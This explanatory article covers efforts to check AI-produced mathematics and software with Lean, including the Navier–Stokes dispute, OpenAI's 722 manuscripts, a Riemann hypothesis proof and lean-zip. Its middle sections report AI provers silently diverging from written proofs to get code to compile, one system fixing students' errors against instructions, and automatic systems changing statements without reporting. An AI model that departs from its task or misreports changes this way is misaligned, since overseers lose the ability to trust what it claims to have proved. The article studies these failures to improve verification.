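Many captains can't read Lean, so the platform asks a second agent, which has not seen the original source, to write out in ordinary mathematics exactly what the Lean code and its definitions state. The captain compares this read-back with the source.

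Chen and colleagues give an example about products of distinct whole numbers between n + 1 and M. According to the Lean statement, some of these numbers multiply to n! exactly when some of them multiply to M!/(n!)². This makes sense because all of them together multiply to M!/n!, so if one group has product n!, the remaining numbers have product M!/(n!)². The agent's read-back also lists details missing from the source: the two groups need not be complements of each other, either may be empty, and the case n = 0 is included. A captain who had intended to exclude that case would notice this. The read-back adds that Lean's convention for division by zero doesn't affect the statement, because (n!)² is never zero.

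There is some evidence that translating out of Lean is more reliable than translating into it. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean and back into ordinary language. Experts judged 40 of 1,155 steps unfaithful. The translation back had errors in only four of these, and in three of the four the Lean had errors too. Translations of research definitions may be less accurate than those of students' exercises. An agent that recognizes a famous theorem from the names in the code might also describe the theorem it expects instead of the one in the code.

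Theo, the system that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built for research papers, checks whether a formal statement matches its source. It first strips the comments from the Lean code, because an AI wrote them and they may describe what the code was supposed to do rather than what it does. Two different models then each compare both the code and a read-back of it with the source. Theo rejects the statement if even one discrepancy is confirmed.

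### Testing a definition with lemmas

Theo also checks each new definition by trying to prove familiar facts about it, much as programmers test a function on inputs with known outputs. Several agents write their own versions of each definition. The system then ranks the versions by how many of the facts the agents could prove about each one, how well it matches the source, and how short it is.

How many errors this catches depends on which facts the agents choose. The faulty definition of even numbers as multiples of three would pass a test that the sum of two even numbers is even, but it would fail a test that 4 is even. Concrete examples are often better tests than general laws, because many different definitions can satisfy the same law. A correct definition may also fail a test if the prover isn't good enough to find the proof.

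### Asking the author

Sometimes the source itself is unclear, so comparing the formal statement with it can't settle what was meant. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that involves the source paper's author. Before writing any Lean, an agent reviews each statement in ordinary language. If context settles the meaning, the agent records its reading, which the author can edit. If not, the agent stops and asks the author. Any repair that would substantially change a main result also goes to the author.

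The system's creators tried it on three of their own papers. In one, on estimating the effect of a treatment during extreme events, five of the seven results were wrong as printed, including the central formula. A reviewing agent constructed a case that satisfied all of the paper's assumptions, but the formula gave 3/2 when the true effect was 3/4. The paper's proof had used a stronger independence assumption than the paper stated. The authors added the missing conditions, and the system then proved revised versions of all seven results in Lean. The system also made 94 interpretations explicit and asked the authors about four points that only they could settle, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample size. In another paper, 15 of 29 results needed revision.

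A faithful Lean version of a false result can't be proved, so a fully automatic system has to give up or change the statement. If it is expected to produce code that compiles, it may change the statement without reporting it. Asking the author avoids this, but authors may overlook the same things twice, and three papers by the system's creators are a small and favorable sample.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

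Besides asking whether a formal statement matches the original, a person may want to know whether a formal proof matches the written one. These turned out to be separate questions in the argument over an AI-produced proof about fluids.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the system proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written paper and a Lean formalization. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the formalization and its verification took 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra. It adds that anyone can now check the Lean proof by machine, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

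Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They object that it doesn't show the written paper is correct, because the two contain different proofs. They don't claim the paper is wrong.

In their first example, the researchers gave ChatGPT a bad proof that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. They asked for the argument in Lean, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof that compiled. But it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the proof they had submitted was still wrong.

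They found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work by comparing the paper with the code:

- **An estimate with an extra derivative.** One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, F. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. In the paper the terms shrink like the third power of the pair's size, and in Lean like the fourth. In two dimensions any power above the second gives a finite total, so the paper's version looks fine, but the Lean code doesn't prove it.
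- **A different bound on pressure.** As part of showing that two solutions must be identical, the paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between them. The Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies. The paper relies on a cited theorem about certain operators, while the Lean proof takes a different route that needs only a simpler fact about them.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof is complete without the paper's versions. The agents may have found the Lean versions easier to prove with the library they had.

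Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. The AI receives a fixed formal statement and a written proof as a guide, and it keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process rewards it for following the written proof, and if the written proof has a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed. In *LeanSide*, experts found that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the system corrected a student's slip, such as a missing matrix transpose, because the step wouldn't otherwise compile, even though its instructions told it to preserve the student's mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) suggests that prompts or training that reward an AI for keeping gaps and errors might help.

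### What a different proof means for the reader

Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to check the formal statement and the integrity of the Lean proof, but not the written proof. OpenAI's description of the code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, gives the statement in ordinary mathematics: for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. This is one of the official alternatives for resolving the prize problem. The statement is faithful to the official one, but it doesn't cover a fluid with no external force, which a reader might have had in mind.

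Someone who wants to learn the method or reuse a lemma has more to check. If they cite the estimate with m + 4 derivatives, they rely on the paper's argument, which needs a human referee like any other. They could instead cite the Lean version with m + 5, if it is strong enough for their purpose. Bastounis and colleagues also worry that a wrong explanation could gain acceptance because the theorem it explains has passed Lean. This would mislead people and future AI models trained on the paper.

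OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. Its description of the code refers to "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers, which is a claim more about results than arguments. Read that way, a different proof of the main theorem is not a failure, but the estimate with m + 4 derivatives is also a result in the paper.

One possible solution is to translate the Lean proof into English and publish that as the paper. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone must check the translation, which they consider just as hard. A person can compare a single statement with its translation in minutes, as on Prove2Me, but comparing a proof of many thousands of lines would take about as long as ordinary refereeing.

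A Lean proof can be kept faithful to the written proof, with some extra work. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues had experts confirm that the Lean proofs of their seven papers follow the original strategies. This let them identify a false lemma in a published proof rather than quietly work around it. *PaperFormalizer* instead changes the paper to match what Lean accepted and marks every change for the author.

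### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation, using an example of a text whose meaning depends on a hard calculation. The example is a textbook passage about a polynomial with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The passage defines N as the smallest natural number n for which no natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ make the polynomial zero. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

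Every number satisfies that equation, but N may not exist. If the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 make it zero for any n, so there is no N. A faithful translator should refuse to translate a remark about a number that doesn't exist, but Lean doesn't prevent a careless translation. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so the careless translation gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts that 4 = 4.

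The theorem is that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether N exists. The proof uses the classic result that for any program, there is a polynomial with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. For that polynomial, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input.

This is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input and which no algorithm can solve in general. If you had a device that solved the halting problem, you could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until you found N. But if N didn't exist, you would go on testing forever without learning that. The researchers construct harder and harder versions, with no upper limit, by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of N. This is what they mean by calling faithful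 translation "harder than any computational problem".

The theorem applies to a translator that never makes a mistake and always answers, either with a faithful translation or with a correct statement that none exists. It doesn't apply to a translator that may also answer "I don't know", or to one that adds the existence of N as an explicit hypothesis and tells the author, though the added hypothesis makes the claim slightly different from the textbook's. Human referees can't decide every such case either, and mathematicians have managed because they rarely define numbers this way. Similarly, people find bugs in programs even though the halting problem rules out a perfect general method for finding them.

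The theorem rules out a fully automatic tool that certifies the faithfulness of every translation, but it doesn't estimate how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers. The measured error rates are better evidence about that, and they vary widely between systems. The default value in the example shows how an unfaithful translation can compile without a warning.

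## What has checking done for mathematics produced by AI?

Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem when Claude formalized it, so the Lean proof changed few minds about whether it was true. Proof checking is more useful when a result is new and no expert has read the proof. AI systems produced hundreds of such results in the autumn of 2026.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for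 Advanced Study about how to publish the results. It also warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

Reports differ on how much of this work came with Lean code, because they count different things:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts |
| 372 | Groups of results |
| About 325 | Manuscripts with some Lean code (45% of 722) |
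| 290 | Theorems with Lean code |
| About 252 | Theorems whose code states the paper's main result |

The 45% and the 290 both come from Xena, where Buzzard doesn't explain why 290 is lower than 325. It is probably lower because several manuscripts can be about the same theorem, since there are about two manuscripts for each group. The percentage depends heavily on the denominator. If the 290 theorems all belong to different groups, 78% of the groups have some Lean code.

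For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code doesn't contain the paper's main result. Paper 194, for example, presents a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations.

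Buzzard suggests asking four questions about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the paper's, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. As of mid-November, nobody had answered all four for many of OpenAI's papers, though Buzzard had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

### What three withdrawals can tell us

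OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The reason was a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Within a day, someone had found a serious error in three of the 722, or 0.4%. We can't infer much from this about how many errors there are, because a mistake is unlikely to be found in a paper that nobody can follow. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the written papers as impenetrable.

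That all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code is also poor evidence that the code prevents errors. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so three picked at random would all lack it about one time in six. If the three papers shared a single mistake, they count as one observation, and the chance rises to 55%. A better reason to trust the papers with code is that a sign error that made the main theorem false would stop a faithful Lean version from compiling. This doesn't protect the 38 or so theorems whose code leaves out the main result, or the argument as written in the paper.

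### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it without a paper, as 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

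The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex numbers s for which that sum has no finite value. The places where the function equals zero determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are called trivial because they are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition, slightly rearranged, is:

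```lean
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, z = -2 * (n + 1)) → z ≠ 1 → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The second line excludes the trivial zeros and z = 1, where the zeta function is infinite but a function in Lean still has to return some number. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* that the definition was in Mathlib before Alpöge released his proof, so he couldn't have worded it to suit himself. People therefore had very little to read before they could trust the result, even though the proof is longer than the Fermat proof.

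Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had most of the machine checks done within hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these times for 20 November:

| Time (UTC) | Check completed |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| 18:17 | Lean's kernel replayed every file |
| 19:05 | The independent kernel nanoda accepted the exported proof, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
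| 21:19 | The verified kernel con-leche accepted it, after just over three minutes on 64 threads, and confirmed that it proves the intended statements |
| 21:55 | A fourth kernel, lean4lean, accepted every file |

The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a doctored library.

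The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of type that it uses. Sutherland had to build a newer version of con-leche. Five calculations also exceeded lean4lean's normal time limit and passed only after he raised it. Someone had to read the output to know that the kernels hadn't found a fault in the proof in either case.

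The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered yes to the first three of the four questions Buzzard had published nine days earlier, and no to the last. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and two separate tools had compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. The kernels had checked an export with no code to run, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could have interfered with the check.

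The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves four other theorems, including the same claim for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked all five. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) explains why each formal statement means what it should and links to the scripts he used, so that others can repeat his checks.

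Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That would be a concern if nobody else had checked the proof, but many other people compiled the same code, and Sutherland published his logs and the exported proof, so a false report would have been easy to expose.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Another, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000. The five statements were unchanged, so nobody had to compare them with the mathematics again. Rubinstein ran the checks on the shorter edition, and by the next day six kernels had accepted it. If Wiles had rewritten his whole proof, referees would have had to check all of it again.

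### Why did this take a day when Wiles's proof took two years?

Lean users certified Alpöge's proof in about a day, whereas nearly two years passed between Wiles's lectures and the publication of a complete proof. The biggest difference is that computers checked Alpöge's proof, so the work depended on having enough machines rather than enough experts in one branch of number theory. People could also divide the work and compare results. Con-leche and the command for running several kernels at once had recently become available, and without them a 17-million-line proof would have been harder to trust.

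But the one-day figure leaves out earlier work. Wiles's reviewers found the gap in his proof after he had presented it, and he needed a year to repair it. Alpöge and Claude had to close every such gap before releasing their proof, because Lean wouldn't have accepted it otherwise. The fair comparison is between one day and the months reviewers spent reading Wiles's argument, excluding the year he spent fixing it.

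On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, an ordinary proof written by a human. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. AI has evidently sped up this kind of reviewing too. But a reported problem may be a mistake, so someone who knows the subject has to check each one, whereas a reader of Alpöge's proof could accept that it was correct without following any of its steps.

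The two kinds of acceptance also differ in how well people understood the proof. By 1995, the experts who accepted Wiles's proof understood how it worked. When Lean's users certified Alpöge's proof, nobody fully understood it, including Alpöge, who said he still had to learn much of the mathematics around it.

People did have an outline within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, describes three stages:

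1. Certain weighted sums over the primes can't exceed their expected value by much more than √x. The proof establishes this over long ranges, each running from some large number Y up to Y³ᐟ². (If Y is 10,000, the range ends at a million.)
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, those sums would break this limit somewhere in the ranges.
3. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the line where the real part is 1/2. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

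The first stage is the difficult one, and it draws on a huge amount of modern number theory. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims without fully proving any of them. A reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those claims.

People can understand a result much sooner if a short proof exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm can solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT in much less than exponential time, and many results in computer science assumed it. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof checked in Lean. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

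Fortnow had already noticed in September that mathematicians were starting to use Lean to claim a theorem before writing a readable proof, which he compares to a time-stamp (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, Computational Complexity, 2026). His example is Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related fluid equations when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Buckmaster announced three results that Lean had verified but held back a fourth because its check hadn't finished. Claiming theorems this way discourages people from announcing proofs that don't work, but it also lets them get credit before they have explained anything.

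### Correct code that is hard to reuse

About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic's team asked Claude how its proof compared with the unfinished human-written one from Buzzard's project. Claude answered that both rest on the same kernel and axioms, so "correctness is not the difference". The two proofs differ in whether people can read the code and build on it.

In the assessment, which Anthropic published, Claude lists these problems:

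- **Repetition.** About two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement from another proof file. The agents had proved each card in isolation.
- **Readability.** Besides the missing comments, many lemmas have machine-generated names, and more than 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. Mathlib itself has two that long.
- **Maintenance.** Besides the 26% of proof files that one Lean upgrade changed, Claude points to some 11,700 files that set their own limits on how long Lean may spend on a calculation, in some cases 2,000 times the default. Mathlib has five such lines.
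- **Generality.** Many famous theorems appear only in the special cases that the Fermat proof needs.

An outsider could verify most of these by running a script on the published code, so it matters little that Claude was assessing its own work. AI might be able to fix the first three, as the rewriting of the Riemann proof suggests. The fourth is harder, because a general version of Ribet's theorem needs a different and longer proof.

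Claude thought that parts of the work could still serve as a reference for Mathlib, which lacked many of the objects the agents had to build, such as Hecke algebras and Néron models. Submitting the files would be harder, because Mathlib's reviewers already had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting in mid-2026. Mathlib's rules also require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them, and nobody understands all 13 million lines of this work.

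### How much lighter could refereeing become?

In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Buzzard predicts that autoformalization will root out errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' workload. He adds that checking mathematics written by language models currently takes a lot of effort because people have to do it. Anthropic expects authors to publish a formal proof alongside the readable one. It thinks formal proofs may be the only practical way to keep up with what AI produces, but doesn't want them to replace readable ones.

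The Riemann proof supports the part of this prediction about correctness, because no group of referees could have read 17 million lines. If OpenAI's manuscripts had all come with complete Lean proofs, referees could have skipped most of the line-by-line checking, but they would still have had to compare the formal statements with the papers, as the 38 incomplete cases show.

Referees also ask whether a result is new, whether the paper credits earlier ideas, and whether anyone could learn from it, none of which a kernel checks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof passed its formal checks, and Avigad and colleagues regard the theorem as settled. Mathematicians were still angry about how the company had obtained the result and who deserved credit for the ideas.

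### The case against formalizing everything quickly

Some enthusiasts want to formalize all existing mathematics as soon as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and five other experienced formalizers also want nearly all of mathematics formalized eventually, but they think a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

They argue that a formal proof of a theorem that everyone already believes adds almost no confidence. Its value has to come from what people can do with it afterwards, such as generalizing it, connecting it to another field or finding a cleaner definition. Code that nobody can work with allows none of this. They say that Claude's Fermat proof "probably has little ongoing value", even though Buzzard had praised it as an achievement. His two judgments are consistent, since AI can be very good at formalizing and still produce a poor library.

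Their best example is a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in higher dimensions. In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results that the project's team was still working on. The team tried to clean up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case but found it easier to discard it and start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues think a poor formalization of known results is worse than none. They fear that millions of dollars could go into libraries nobody uses, and that a conspicuous failure would make it hard to try again, could discourage good research, and could set the field back by decades.

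The sphere-packing case shows that bad code can waste people's time, but it doesn't show lasting harm. The team carried on, as Buzzard has with his own Fermat project. February's code may also be a poor guide to what AI writes now. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who formalizes his own papers, remembers that month's code as extremely poor and says AI code has improved dramatically since. The objection is also much weaker for new results, because even ugly code can settle doubts about them. Avigad and colleagues accept that Lean settled real doubt about Navier–Stokes.

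They think two projects by AI companies went well. OpenAI worked on the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Anthropic worked on how densely the zeros of the zeta function can occur. Both projects improved mathematicians' understanding, and other researchers built on them.

### Believing a theorem and understanding it

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montréal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

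Friedman's argument starts from the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue. A prover makes a claim, and a skeptic refuses to believe it until the argument leaves no choice. Lean mechanizes the skeptic's half, but Friedman thinks people lose something when they no longer play the skeptic themselves. He borrows David Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing will fail, and will see from the attempt why the claim is true. Friedman thinks mathematicians develop intuition by testing claims this way for years. He once described a problem to a famous mathematician, who worked out in one conversation which assumptions it needed, which had taken Friedman and his adviser months.

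One reply is that mathematicians already take most of the theorems they cite on trust, and a Lean check is much easier to repeat than a referee's private judgment. This answers the worry about knowledge better than the worry about intuition. When a referee vouches for a proof, at least one person besides the author has usually thought it through. With Alpöge's proof, people had good reason to believe the theorem before anyone had thought the proof through.

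On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, who include Terence Tao, accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is a proxy for the real aim of understanding, and the race to solve famous problems is harming mathematics.

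Solving a famous problem was a good proxy for adding to mathematical understanding when it required someone to have a new idea and explain it to referees. A Lean certificate removes the need to explain. The complaint that AI proofs add little understanding is a reason not to treat a problem as finished once Lean has accepted a solution. It isn't a reason to stop checking AI proofs, because a wrong proof adds even less understanding. Alpöge seems to agree, since he intends to work on understanding the argument and writing it up properly.

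### Authors who check their own papers

Most mathematicians will probably use Lean on a smaller scale. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he checks his own research. He took a course on Lean in autumn 2025, and although he thinks he was probably its worst student, about ten hours of class time were enough for him to judge later whether AI had formalized his papers correctly. Within a month of starting in February 2026, he and a co-author had two joint papers formalized in Lean. More than a dozen others in his research community have since done the same.

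Taylor also uses Lean while a paper is in progress. A long paper on differential equations may exceed 100 pages and have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together. He has parts checked as he goes, and knowing that one is right lets him take more risks with the next. He lets AI work almost alone when he only wants to know whether a theorem is correct, but he guides the definitions and statements himself when he wants to explore how a proof or a whole field fits together. He thinks the deepest understanding comes from formalization that people lead throughout, because they have to find the best way to state and prove each result.

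He is a favourable case because he has access to a leading AI model and helpful colleagues, one of whom built a Lean library for their field. He also wrote the papers, so he knows what each theorem is supposed to mean and can spot a wrong formal statement after only ten hours of lessons. A referee has to work out the intended meaning from the text, and can ask the author when it is unclear. OpenAI's manuscripts list only the company as author, so a reader has no mathematician to ask.

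## Can AI-written software be checked the same way?

Claude's agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in the Fermat run, but all of it was mathematics, so any lesson for software is an inference. The inference has some basis, because Lean's kernel checks a proof about a program by the same rules as a proof about elliptic curves. The difficulty is in stating what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line and hasn't changed in more than 350 years, whereas few programs come with a precise account of what they should do. Ehrenborg also cautions in *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* that the techniques behind AI's most impressive mathematical proofs don't carry over directly to software.

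### A specification, a model and a proof

To verify a program formally, someone has to write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a model, which describes the program's behavior in the proof assistant's language. The proof then shows that the model always meets the specification.

If the mathematical model of a program is wrong, a theorem about it can be true and still useless. For example, a program might find the average of two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum. A reasonable specification is that the answer lies between the two inputs. If the model uses ordinary whole numbers, the proof takes a few lines. But the real program might store each number in eight bits, which can hold values from 0 to 255, and start again from 0 when a sum passes 255. Then 200 + 100 comes out as 44, and the program gives the average as 22.

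One way to keep the model close to the program is to write the program in Lean, so that the proof is about the same code that Lean compiles. Another is to translate existing code into Lean. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI provers supply the proofs. With both methods, people must still trust the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor.

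The security firm Zellic avoids this by proving properties of the finished instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers everything a small Linux program does, made with frontier AI models and human experts. A compiler bug can't undermine such a proof, but people have to trust a Lean description of what each processor instruction does.

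Requiring programmers to supply proofs with their code is an older idea than AI coding. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code for people who need to run programs from strangers. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. The producer sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. A small checker on the user's machine works out from the program what needs to be proved, then checks whether the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program in transit, the checker rejects it unless the proof still shows that it follows the policy and is therefore safe to run.

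An AI model can take the place of the stranger who supplies the program and proof in Necula and Lee's scheme. The talk *Provably Safe AI* calls this "vericoding": a person writes the specification, AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects them. But Necula and Lee's user could write one policy and apply it to every program, while each new program in vericoding may need its own specification.

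### What lean-zip proved

The best-known test of this on everyday software is lean-zip. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a C library for compressing data that countless systems use. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
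2. The Lean version passed zlib's existing tests.
3. Claude stated the most important properties as theorems and proved them.
4. Claude started on a faster version, with a proof that it always gives the same results. This step was still unfinished at the end of February.

Claude had no special training in theorem proving and very little human guidance. The conference organizer AI Engineer (2026) puts the work at about a week and the proof at 32,000 lines. With shorter names, the main theorem reads:

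```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Here `data` is any sequence of bytes, `level` is the compression setting, and `.ok` means the decompressor finishes without an error. So if you compress any file smaller than 1 GiB at any setting and then decompress it, you get the original back. No set of tests could establish this, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ different files of 100 bytes alone.

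The program lean-zip may still work on files above the size limit. De Moura explains that Claude's proof gives the program a fixed budget of steps, known as fuel, and that this budget is sure to be enough below 1 GiB. He expects a human engineer would have removed the limit. The limit isn't in the plain-language requirement, and someone who read only a summary of the project wouldn't know about it.

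A more serious weakness is that a useless program can satisfy the same requirement:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : ByteArray := data

theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) :
    decompress (compress data) = data := rfl
```

This "compressor" changes nothing, and Lean accepts the proof in one step. Lean-zip's tests show that it is a real compressor, but the round-trip theorem alone doesn't establish that. The theorem also doesn't limit the compressed file's size or the program's memory use and running time. Speed can be a problem for programs written in Lean. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes an experimental Lean decompressor for another format, Zstandard, that runs ten times slower than the standard tool.

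The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A decompressor often has to open damaged downloads and files attackers designed to crash it, and a program could meet the round-trip requirement and still mishandle those.

Finally, the theorem is about the Lean code, not the machine code that runs. Carlsson and Rönning (2022) tried to close this gap without AI in their master's thesis, *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*. They set out to prove that a similar compressor is reversible, and used CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, to produce the finished program.

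### Bugs outside the proof

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in spring 2026 that a programmer spent trying to break lean-zip with Claude's help. The programmer first deleted the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that run another program on huge numbers of altered inputs to detect crashes. They ran lean-zip almost 106 million times in about 19 hours. Claude also made 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on the original zlib.

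The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. They did lead to two bugs in parts that the proofs don't cover:

- **In Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program asks for memory to hold an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. On a 64-bit machine, numbers start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes turns into a request for 23. The program can then write far more data than fits. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger this, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
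- **In the archive reader.** ZIP files list the size of their contents. Lean-zip's archive reader believed a file that claimed to contain several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), asked for that much memory and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program compares the claim with the file's real size first.

Claude had proved nothing about the archive reader, and its proofs assumed that the runtime was correct. The blogger compares this with an earlier test of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Researchers ran it on random programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified parts that optimize code.

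The result is good evidence that the proofs work where they apply. Fuzzers mainly detect crashes and memory errors, though, so they wouldn't have caught poor compression. Runtime bugs like this one also affect software differently from mathematics. A fault in Lean's runtime affects a theorem only if it causes the kernel to accept an invalid proof, but a compiled program depends on the runtime every time it runs, and an attacker may choose the input.

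### The price of a proof

Before AI, the standard example of a large verified program was seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core that controls access to memory and hardware, unrelated to Lean's kernel). According to ImperialViolet, the seL4 team reported in a retrospective that they spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for every line of C. Because verification took so much work, hardly anyone outside a few specialized fields could justify it.

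ImperialViolet reports that several AI models can now prove properties of this kind in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models worked on a function that builds a table for the Zstandard decompressor. They proved, among other things, that the table has the right size and that the decompressor can never jump to an entry that doesn't exist. They had to rewrite some of the function because its original style made proofs harder. The blogger warns that for systems larger than this one function, the effort may grow too fast even for modern models.

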